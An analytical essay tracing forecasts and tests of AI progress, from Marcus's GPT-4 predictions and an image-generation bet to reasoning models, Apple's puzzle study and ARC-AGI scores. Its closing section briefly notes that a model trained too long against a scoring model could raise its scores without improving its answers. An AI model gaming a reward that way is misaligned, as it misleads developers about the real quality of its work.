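On Christmas Day 2022 Marcus, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, made a longer list of predictions. GPT-4 had finished training months earlier, and he knew several people who had tried it and been impressed. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown", then predicted seven disappointments. Shortened, with scores based mainly on GPT-4's first year, they were:

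| Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4 will make many stupid errors that are hard to foresee. | Users kept finding them. | Right, but very safe |
| 2. It will solve many old test items, but its reasoning will stay unreliable and its medical advice untrustworthy. | It answered Alexander's fifteen prompts and struggled with altered tasks. It got 75 percent on a test of medical knowledge, up from 53. | Right |
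| 3. Hallucinations will be common and easy to induce. | OpenAI admitted to hallucinations, and Marcus found them "rampant" in Bing's search tool. | Right, though "common" is vague |
| 4. Programmers won't be able to connect its output reliably to other software. | Companies built products on it, and xcorr found that it almost always used the format requested. | Partly wrong |
| 5. It won't be a general intelligence able to take on arbitrary tasks. | It wasn't. | Right |
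| 6. Alignment with human values will remain unsolved. | It did. | Right, but very safe |
| 7. Trustworthy general AI will need more structure and built-in knowledge, and within a decade the field will shift toward combining methods. | The decade runs to 2032. | Open |

The second prediction is the most useful of the seven. Marcus had predicted that GPT-4 would solve many of the specific items in earlier tests, so its success on the fifteen prompts was consistent with his view. He expected it to fail on longer and more complex problems instead. Davis later wrote in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* that no existing AI could reliably solve word problems that combined elementary math with common sense.

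Marcus judged his own predictions generously. In April 2023, in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, he wrote that none of his predictions about GPT-4 had proved incorrect. It was still too early to judge the seventh. Around New Year 2025 he wrote more carefully that the seven had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending.

One reader of his newsletter disputed the first four. The reader fairly objected that the first was worded so that it could hardly be wrong. The reader called the second wrong because GPT-4 could answer physics questions and find its way through a maze, but an unreliable reasoner can sometimes do both. On the third, the reader argued that hallucinations had become less frequent, which may be true, but they could still be common. The reader thought the fourth was "probably wrong", and of the four it counts most against Marcus.

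Shortly before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus republished the list as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. He replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5", trimmed a few lines and revealed at the end that he had reused the list. It was a good joke about how little had changed, but it also exposed a weakness in the predictions, none of which included an error rate. Most of them would still have come true if GPT-5 had made a tenth as many mistakes as GPT-4.

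### Why GPT-4 couldn't isolate size

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, the computing power used to train it, and how it had built the training data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore couldn't work out how much of the improvement came from a larger model and how much from more or better text.

The company did publish some evidence in favor of scaling. Shortly after the training run began, it predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own computer code with the formula

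L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training. The constant c is a floor below which the loss can't fall, a feature missing from the 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues. OpenAI estimated a, b and c from models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the prediction was very accurate. The regularity that Marcus had warned might stop had lasted for at least one more model.

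OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write working programs for problems in a collection called HumanEval, based on models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. This is better evidence for Alexander than the loss, because a program has to work, not just sound plausible. GPT-4 also did well on a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which models had previously got worse as they grew, so Marcus could remove at least one task from his provisional "wall" of such tasks.

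On multiple-choice questions, the base model did as well on average as the version further trained with human ratings. The exam gains must therefore have come mostly from the original training rather than from instruction tuning, but they could be due to size, data or any improvements in method.

Marcus complained that GPT-4 was a step backwards for science because "we don't know how big it is". He was right, but in the same article he wrote that massive scaling hadn't led to a revolution and that GPT-4 was no massive win for the scaling hypothesis. Without knowing how much larger GPT-4 was than GPT-3, he couldn't tell how strongly it tested that hypothesis, and Alexander couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from size.

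## What did the three-year bet on image prompts show?

Alexander and his reader Vitor fixed their questions, deadline and judge three years in advance, which nobody had done for the text prompts. Alexander won. GPT-4o drew all five agreed scenes correctly in June 2025, while DALL-E 2 had drawn none of them in 2022. Marcus accepted the result but quickly found other scenes that GPT-4o couldn't draw, and newer models still often fail when a prompt sets several conditions.

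The bet was about compositionality, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts and their relations. DALL-E 2 usually included most of the things a prompt mentioned but often attached details to the wrong ones. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

### The terms

Alexander and Vitor negotiated in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander first offered $100 that an AI would manage a single stained-glass picture before 2025. Vitor wanted three out of five, with different styles and different ways of combining the details. They settled on these prompts, slightly reworded here:

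1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball.

On June 1, 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator that either of them could access, and they would use it to produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win the $100 if three of the five prompts had at least one image that was correct "in every particular". Gwern Branwen, whose essay on the scaling hypothesis had argued for Alexander's side of the larger question, would settle any disagreement.

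Vitor had said truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence. GPT-4o is not a general intelligence, but it drew the pictures, so either the problem was easier than Vitor thought or these five prompts were a poor test of whether anyone had truly solved it.

### From none to five

| Date | Model | Alexander's count | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
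| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 (cat, llama, basketball) | 1 (cat), by Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | | 2 (cat, basketball), by Surge AI's raters |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 (cat, llama, basketball) | 4 (all but the raven), by a reader |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern agreed that Alexander had won |

Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. Edwin Chen's company Surge AI then asked ten raters to check the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. Five accepted the best picture of the llama, while others thought the bell was a globe or wasn't attached to the animal. None of the raters thought any of the robots looked like a farmer.

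Surge AI also had 20 people compare Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's without knowing which were which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. Alexander had scored Imagen at three and DALL-E 2 at zero, so he had probably graded Imagen too kindly, and he withdrew the claim.

Alexander had also cited Imagen as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough to improve compositionality. But Imagen differed from DALL-E 2 in design as well as size. A reader of Marcus's newsletter explained that DALL-E 2 had learned language by matching captions to pictures, which a model can do fairly well while ignoring word order. Imagen used a language model trained on ordinary text, where word order matters much more. This change still fits Alexander's original guess that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problems.

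Alexander's forecast about OpenAI did worse. On Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, he expected that within a year or two a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve all these problems. When Surge AI tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024, it got nine of ten cat pictures and two of ten basketball pictures right, but failed every time on the other three prompts. It never put the key in the raven's mouth or the bell near the llama's tail. Midjourney, a rival image generator, got all 50 of its pictures wrong.

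Alexander may have won the bet with Imagen 3 by December 2024, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline. GPT-4o then produced all five scenes on the first try. Gwern was willing to call the basketball red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. Surge AI had been stricter about orange basketballs, but Alexander needed only three of the five scenes to pass.

Alexander wrongly gave GPT-4o's release date as May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) dates the image generator's launch to March 25, 2025. The programmer Simon Willison noted in his own *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that OpenAI had announced GPT-4o in May 2024 and released this feature more than ten months later, so Alexander may have mixed up the years. The mistake doesn't affect the bet, since March was also before the deadline.

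### Were ten attempts too many?

Vitor decided soon after making the bet that its terms were too generous to Alexander. He wrote in a comment on Marcus's newsletter that counting only the best of ten pictures made the task too easy for the AI, but he didn't try to withdraw.

The arithmetic supports him. If each picture has a chance p of being right, the chance of at least one success in ten is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^10

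and if p is the same for all five prompts, the chance of passing at least three is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

Alexander could have won the bet with a model that got most pictures wrong. His chance of winning would have been about even if the model got one picture in 15 right, 77 percent if it got one in ten right, and 99 percent if it got one in five right.

The three-out-of-five rule protected Vitor from losing to a model that was very good at just one scene. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right, or 22 percent. That would almost certainly have won the bet if the successes had been spread evenly across the scenes, but nine of them were cats in top hats.

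GPT-4o's result doesn't depend on the extra attempts. A model that got half of such pictures right would get five in a row right about 3 percent of the time, so GPT-4o's success rate on these prompts was probably higher than half. Five pictures are too few to tell whether it was 60 percent or 99 percent.

The terms had other weaknesses. Alexander chose the model and did much of the grading himself. The second prompt was ambiguous, because either the man or the cat could be wearing the top hat, although most of Surge AI's raters thought it was the cat. The prompts had also been public for three years. Vitor saw the bet as a way to state his intuitions so that they could turn out wrong, and to make it harder to change the criteria later. It did that fairly well, since Surge AI could hold Alexander to the words he had written, and Vitor conceded in the end. He never thought the bet would settle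 the question scientifically.

### The July 2025 exchange

Alexander announced his win on July 8, 2025, and Marcus replied the next day. Marcus agreed that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was "markedly better than DALL-E 2". But he accused Alexander of celebrating as though he had proved that AI had mastered compositionality, when he had proved only that it could now draw these five scenes.

He was right about the wording. Alexander began his post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", but the terms required only three pictures. In 2022 he had been more careful, saying he wasn't claiming that Imagen had fully mastered compositionality.

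To show that GPT-4o hadn't either, Marcus asked for five figures in a row on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed all four times. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misread its pictures when Marcus asked what was wrong with them. Five figures should have been well within its range, since OpenAI had said at the launch that it could handle up to 10 to 20 different objects.

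This prompt was harder than Alexander's because it contained about twice as many details, and most of them contradicted what bears, dogs and bicycles normally look like. Suppose a model gets each detail right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will draw a scene with five details correctly 59 percent of the time, but a scene with 12 only 28 percent of the time. It would fail the 12-detail scene four times in a row about a quarter of the time. Marcus's four failures therefore show that GPT-4o was unreliable on complicated scenes, but not whether the cause was the number of details or their strangeness.

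Marcus called the bet "stupid" because developers can fix any known problem by adding training data made for it, but that probably isn't why GPT-4o succeeded. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub in which a scientist held up a red basketball resting on a blue frisbee, a scene about as complicated as the ones in the bet. A reader of Astral Codex Ten altered two of Marcus's 2022 challenges and got good pictures of a horse riding a cowboy and of a stack of colored blocks, but had much less success with a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch set to 3:20. The reader used the free version of ChatGPT and wasn't sure that GPT-4o had made the pictures.

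Other models were further behind. In June 2025, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's new Imagen 4 had failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. He had used the same scene in 2022 to show that the first Imagen copied common arrangements instead of following the prompt. The bet counted only the best model available, so its result is weak evidence of how reliable image generators were in general.

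Alexander answered that he had already covered nearly all of this. His victory post included GPT-4o's failed attempt to draw a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper, with a basketball under one arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. His reply was fair, but he had treated the failure as a "discordant note" in a story of success, while Marcus thought it was the main finding.

Vitor complained instead that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologized for it and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed that this was bad behavior and apologized. But he had written in the victory post that he and Vitor "agreed that robots could stand in" for people, which is hard to reconcile with the apology if the robots were the adjustment Vitor meant.

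### Rabbits with four ears

On the day Alexander announced his win, Davis finished a more informative test. For *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), he repeated all 17 prompts he had given ChatGPT in November 2024, including the ones it had passed. He gave ChatGPT three tries at each and described what was wrong after every failure.

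In November 2024 ChatGPT-4o had failed 11 of the 17. In July 2025 it failed only four of those 11 and none of the six it had passed. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears, a rabbit with human ears and a violin with no bridge. Davis called the improvement very substantial and said that most of the remaining mistakes were much closer to the target. The November pictures presumably came from DALL-E, though, since GPT-4o's own image generator didn't come out until March 2025.

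The four prompts that still failed were for an airplane with eagle's wings instead of its own, a coffee cup with many holes, a bicycle with orange pedals and a bicycle without wheels. The airplane had its ordinary wings as well as the eagle's. The AI eventually drew a bicycle without wheels, but the chain was broken, and Davis concluded that the AI had "no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic". A new prompt for a bicycle with both pedals visible also failed.

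Some of these are failures of physical knowledge rather than compositionality. ChatGPT drew a cup with many holes, for example, but Davis rejected it because the coffee in it would have leaked out. Many people can't draw a working bicycle either. The airplane is a clearer failure, because Davis told ChatGPT exactly what was wrong and it still didn't remove the wings.

Marcus stressed the failures that remained. In *What scaling does and doesn't buy you*, he praised the graphics of Google's image editor Nano Banana but said that it still struggled with parts and wholes, which he blamed on the "extended form of mimicry" behind such systems. Davis's results suggest that these systems, whether or not they work by mimicry, were quickly getting better at parts and wholes too.

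### Image models in 2026

Surge AI's raters haven't published another round on the original five prompts, and GPT-4o's perfect score left little reason for one. Researchers have moved on to prompts with more conditions. Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026), in *LogicVal*, used scenes of colored cubes, spheres and cylinders, much like the red sphere and blue cube that DALL-E 2 had muddled in 2022. A typical condition was that every cube must have a sphere behind it. Each picture also had to contain the right number of objects. People checked the results, and the share of fully correct pictures fell steeply as the conditions multiplied:

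| Conditions in the prompt | Gemini 3 Pro Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85% | 58% |
| Three | 48% | 20% |
| Six | 20% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable because more conditions give a model more chances to fail. Ignoring miscounted objects, Gemini met single conditions 89 percent of the time. If it met six conditions independently at that rate, about half of its pictures would meet all six (0.89^6 ≈ 0.50), and miscounting would lower that only slightly. The actual figure was 20 percent, so combining conditions seems to be difficult in itself. Abraham and colleagues suggested that models need explicit reasoning to plan where the objects go, which is similar to Alexander's idea of drawing part of a picture and then checking the prompt.

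Gemini also rarely detected impossible prompts. Abraham and colleagues told the models to draw an empty scene if a prompt's conditions contradicted each other. Gemini did so for 23 percent of the contradictory prompts, and GPT-Image-2 for at most 1 percent.

These figures may understate what the models can do. To save money, Abraham and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2 at a low-quality setting and made one picture for each wording of a prompt, although the bet allowed ten. They used only 25 solvable prompts with six conditions. OpenAI has also released a newer system, announced on November 4 in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

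Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argued that scaling can't close such gaps, partly because captions almost never say what is absent from a picture and partly because the models' design doesn't suit strict logic. The lack of such captions doesn't seem to be a firm limit, since Gemini got more than 90 percent right on a group of *LogicVal* conditions that included rules such as "no object is a sphere". Its lowest score for a single condition was 53 percent, on rules about how every object of some kind must relate to others, which fits the second reason better.

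A small example from the same year shows that the number of attempts still matters. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked for a spider missing its left front leg. ChatGPT removed a different leg, and when he asked it to correct the mistake, it drew a five-legged spider with a piece of leg floating nearby. Someone with more experience of image generators later got the right spider after a few attempts, so the model might well have passed a test that allowed ten tries, though it would have failed one that allowed a single try.

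Marcus's prediction that clear failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 therefore looks likely to come true. If the best model in a test gets four out of five six-condition scenes wrong, finding a failure doesn't take long, though Marcus didn't say how many minutes or attempts count as easy. He also predicted that the cause would be "limitations inherent in LLMs", which finding more failures can't confirm.

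Marcus's newer examples support his case less well. The GPT-4o errors he found in July 2025 were "evident even to a teenager". For *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, he asked a newer version of ChatGPT for a tall tandem bicycle with a rack and panniers, and objected that the rear gear mechanism was inside the back wheel. He admitted that the average person couldn't complete the task either.

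## Which failures did reasoning models remove, and which remained?

The explicit reasoning that Abraham and colleagues recommended for image models had already transformed text models. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Such models have since removed most failures on problems with checkable answers, including very hard mathematics. They seem to have done less to reduce false statements or to improve results on tasks without a right answer.

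### From a prompt to a training method

The idea became popular as a prompting trick. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to questions for text-davinci-002, the model that Davis and Marcus tested in June 2022. The model's score rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on one set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM-8K. It also got better at keeping track of things, such as whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each flipped it or left it alone. Its score on those questions rose from 54 percent, about what guessing would give, to 88 percent.

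Writing out steps helps because a language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each word, so it has little chance to work anything out if it has to answer immediately. When it writes the steps first, it can do more computing before it answers, and each result becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next step.

The trick didn't help with common sense. The model's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. Marcus was suspicious of the excitement on Twitter and asked Davis to test the prompt. Davis first tried his question about Sally's dead cow, and the prompt failed. The model wrote out steps, from burying the cow to the birth of a new one, but started from a premise it should have rejected.

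Reasoning models learn from experience which steps lead to right answers. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of AI reasoning, described o1 as applying "let's think step by step" in training as well as in use. OpenAI explained the training only in general terms, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the first version of its model, it took a base model and repeated three steps:

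1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same question in mathematics, programming or logic.
2. Ordinary software checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the code on test cases. It rewards solutions that pass, and gives equal weight to whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the right places.
3. The training software makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

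The third step uses a score called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 solutions are right, and a right one earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the reward for layout), the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already answer some of the time.

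DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, during which it produced about 5.3 million solutions. Its score on AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, without anyone showing it examples of good reasoning. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it began to write "wait" and go back over its work. It also mixed English and Chinese within solutions, but DeepSeek reduced this mixing in a later version with more training. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, so whether such gains count as scaling depends on the definition.

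A trained model can use more computing power on a hard question by writing for longer or trying several times. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 scored 74 percent on AIME with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 83 percent, and having another program choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 percent.

### From AIME to new theorems

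GPT-4o, which did not have this training, got 12 percent on the same AIME problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 got 77 percent and GPT-4o got 51 percent. o1 also beat the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited to take the test. It improved on GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but by only eight in biology, and OpenAI's raters didn't prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o on some writing tasks.

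Models then improved at mathematics much faster than most forecasters had expected. Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94 percent by September on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with checkable answers. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026.

AI has also proved new theorems. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself. Claude's counterexample proves the answer is no, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported. In 2022, Aaronson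 had listed original proofs among the things he would watch for by the end of the decade.

None of this was among the failures that Marcus and Davis had listed, and a model can prove theorems while failing at something easy. The ARC-AGI tests are more relevant because their puzzles are meant to be easy for people. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games with no instructions. The main scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and ARC Prize's *Results*:

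| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3, preview | 75.7% or 87.5% | | |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | | below 3% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

The preview of o3 got its lower score with six attempts per puzzle, at a cost of about $26 per puzzle, and its higher score with 1,024 attempts, at $4,560 per puzzle. People charged about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained the system on most of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it was unclear how much the training had helped. Even with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the preview failed about 9 percent of a larger public set of puzzles that people find straightforward.

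ARC-AGI-2 seemed at first to restore the old gap between people and models. ARC Prize expected a smart person to score over 95 percent without practice, but found that the released o3 scored below 3 percent at its low and medium settings. A year and a half later the gap had closed, even for small systems working offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the foundation's public contest rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. Frieder (2026), who describes his entry in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87 on the public leaderboard with an open model and four graphics processors. His system had several copies of the model write and test programs to turn each puzzle's input grid into its output grid.

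### Testing last year's model

In February 2025 Todd accused Marcus of criticizing limitations that AI had already overcome. Marcus had found mistakes in ChatGPT's answers and called the excitement about AGI an example of "the madness of crowds". But he had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o. When Marcus asked for a table of all the US states with their population, area and income, GPT-4o left some out. Todd paid $20 a month for o1, which listed all 50 and could also add a column counting the vowels in each state's name.

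Todd was right that a claim about how close AI is to general intelligence should rest on the best model available, but Marcus's results were a fair warning to the many people who used the free version. Todd tried each question only about once, and he replaced the Canadian provinces in Marcus's vowel question with US states because he was running out of patience. He acknowledged that o1's table probably contained some errors.

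Todd's history of the dispute was less accurate. He wrote that GPT-3 had solved most of the GPT-2 problems and that Marcus then made a new list of 15. The article he quoted, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, came out in 2020 and gave six examples. Fifteen is the total number of prompts Alexander took from both articles.

Some readers thought the post was unfair to Marcus, and one said he willingly admits mistakes when people point them out without attacking him. Another had tried this three or four times and found Marcus's replies frustrating. Todd admitted he'd had doubts about publishing the post, and said he and Marcus had since partly reconciled on Twitter.

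### Apple's puzzles

The strongest criticism of reasoning models in 2025 came from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, and that models were less likely to have memorized. They chose four:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg is free.
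- Checker jumping: swap red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space.
- River crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor among other agents when their own is absent.
- Blocks world: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Each model got 25 attempts at every size of each puzzle, and software checked every move. Two of the reasoning models were also compared with versions that lacked the extra reasoning. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without it did as well or better and used fewer words. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed every time.

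As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same size, and the same happened with the checkers. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble carrying out a procedure exactly, even when they didn't have to discover it. Marcus had been saying something close to this about neural networks since 1998, and Shojaee and colleagues cited his book on the subject.

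The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi helps in judging the result. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then put the n − 1 back on top. If M(n) is the number of moves, M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so n disks take 2^n − 1. The table shows how quickly this grows, along with the length of the answer at ten word fragments per move and the chance of a perfect answer for a model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time:

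| Disks | Moves | Word fragments | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A model can therefore go from near-perfect scores to near zero without becoming any worse at single moves. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also appeared to get worse at single moves as the puzzle grew. With ten disks, it often made its first mistake at around move 100, which suggests that it got about 1 percent of its moves wrong. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle 73 percent of the time, but it actually solved it almost every time. With 12 disks, it failed before move 50.

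### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. Apple's researchers had let the models write at most 64,000 word fragments. A 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, so any model that tried to list all the moves was bound to fail. Models also sometimes stopped by choice. In one published transcript, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short.

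Lawsen's best point was that river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three have no solution, yet Apple's software had counted every attempt at them as a failure. This was a serious mistake, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't get three pairs across, which can be done in 11 moves, and usually went wrong after about four moves.

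The output limit doesn't explain the failures on smaller towers either. As Lawsen admitted, most models failed on towers of fewer than nine disks, where a full answer would have used less than a tenth of the limit. He thought the models' estimates of the available space might be wrong.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though he couldn't afford many trials. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have remembered it. If they already knew the method but couldn't apply it hundreds of times in a row without a mistake, that would explain why giving it to them made no difference.

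Many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, as Marcus acknowledged in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, where he welcomed Apple's paper. Shojaee and colleagues, who wrote the paper, didn't test any people. A fair comparison would let people use pencil and paper, since the models could write notes.

Later tests supported parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer no longer mattered. The models still had trouble at around eight disks, but they solved solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

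Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a small language model the method and asked it for one move at a time. For each move they collected answers until one was ahead of the others by a fixed number of votes. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer it might give, the chance that the wrong one gets ahead by k votes first is

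1 ÷ (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

With p at 99 percent and a lead of four votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 96 million, so a million moves would probably contain no mistakes. The model had no special training in reasoning. Ordinary code divided up the work and counted the votes. Marcus recommends this sort of combination of model and code.

### Games without instructions

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder. The test consists of games in which the player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles, and kept games that people could solve. In July, GPT-5.6 still scored only 7.8 percent.

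Part of the problem was how ARC Prize ran the test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's researchers let GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning from one move to the next and shorten the record when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 finished all six levels with the two settings on.

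The difference was still large for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when it kept its earlier reasoning. A person playing a game doesn't forget every thought between moves, so the second condition seems the fairer comparison with people. But good notes should have been enough, so the lower score still suggests a weakness in the model's note-taking.

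Astra also learned quickly. At its highest setting, and with its reasoning kept, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. That median covered only people who completed the level, so it is a fairly demanding standard. ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best player, but decided that this rewarded luck, as it explained in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

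Astra's notes are evidence on whether language models can have a world model. In them, Astra made up a shorthand for each game to record where things were, how they affected one another and which moves should come next. When it could run code, it wrote small programs that found routes through a maze, predicted where guards would go and checked those predictions against what happened. In 2022 Marcus wrote that a large language model on its own would not develop a genuine causal model of the world. Astra built working causal models, at least of small worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize warned that the games are far less complex than real life.

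Cheaper models remain far behind. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, at 2.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10 percent. Anyone who tests a cheap model can still find simple failures quickly, and Marcus's test of GPT-4o had the same weakness.

Finding a simple puzzle that defeats the best models takes much more work than it did in 2022, when Davis needed only one try. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation had to invent new games and pay hundreds of people to play them, and the best models had mastered the games within six months. Working out why a model failed also took a lot of work. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

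In 2024 ARC Prize proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Two years later it was considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves, which are not easy for ordinary people. This may mean that puzzles easy for people and hard for AI are running out, but AI still failed at other kinds of easy task. In 2026 the best image models still made mistakes when a picture had to meet several conditions, and a tester needed only a few attempts to find one.

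### Answers that nobody can check

The training method helps explain which failures have lasted. DeepSeek could automatically reward a right answer in algebra, but software can't easily check whether an essay is wise or a joke is funny. DeepSeek had a second model score answers of that kind, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. With more steps, the main model could learn to get higher scores without improving its answers.

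Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This gap is a more serious limitation than a puzzle that models still fail, because much ordinary work is open-ended. Failures on open-ended tasks are also hard to count, because sensible people can disagree about whether a piece of legal advice was bad, whereas anyone can check whether a disk is on the wrong peg in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

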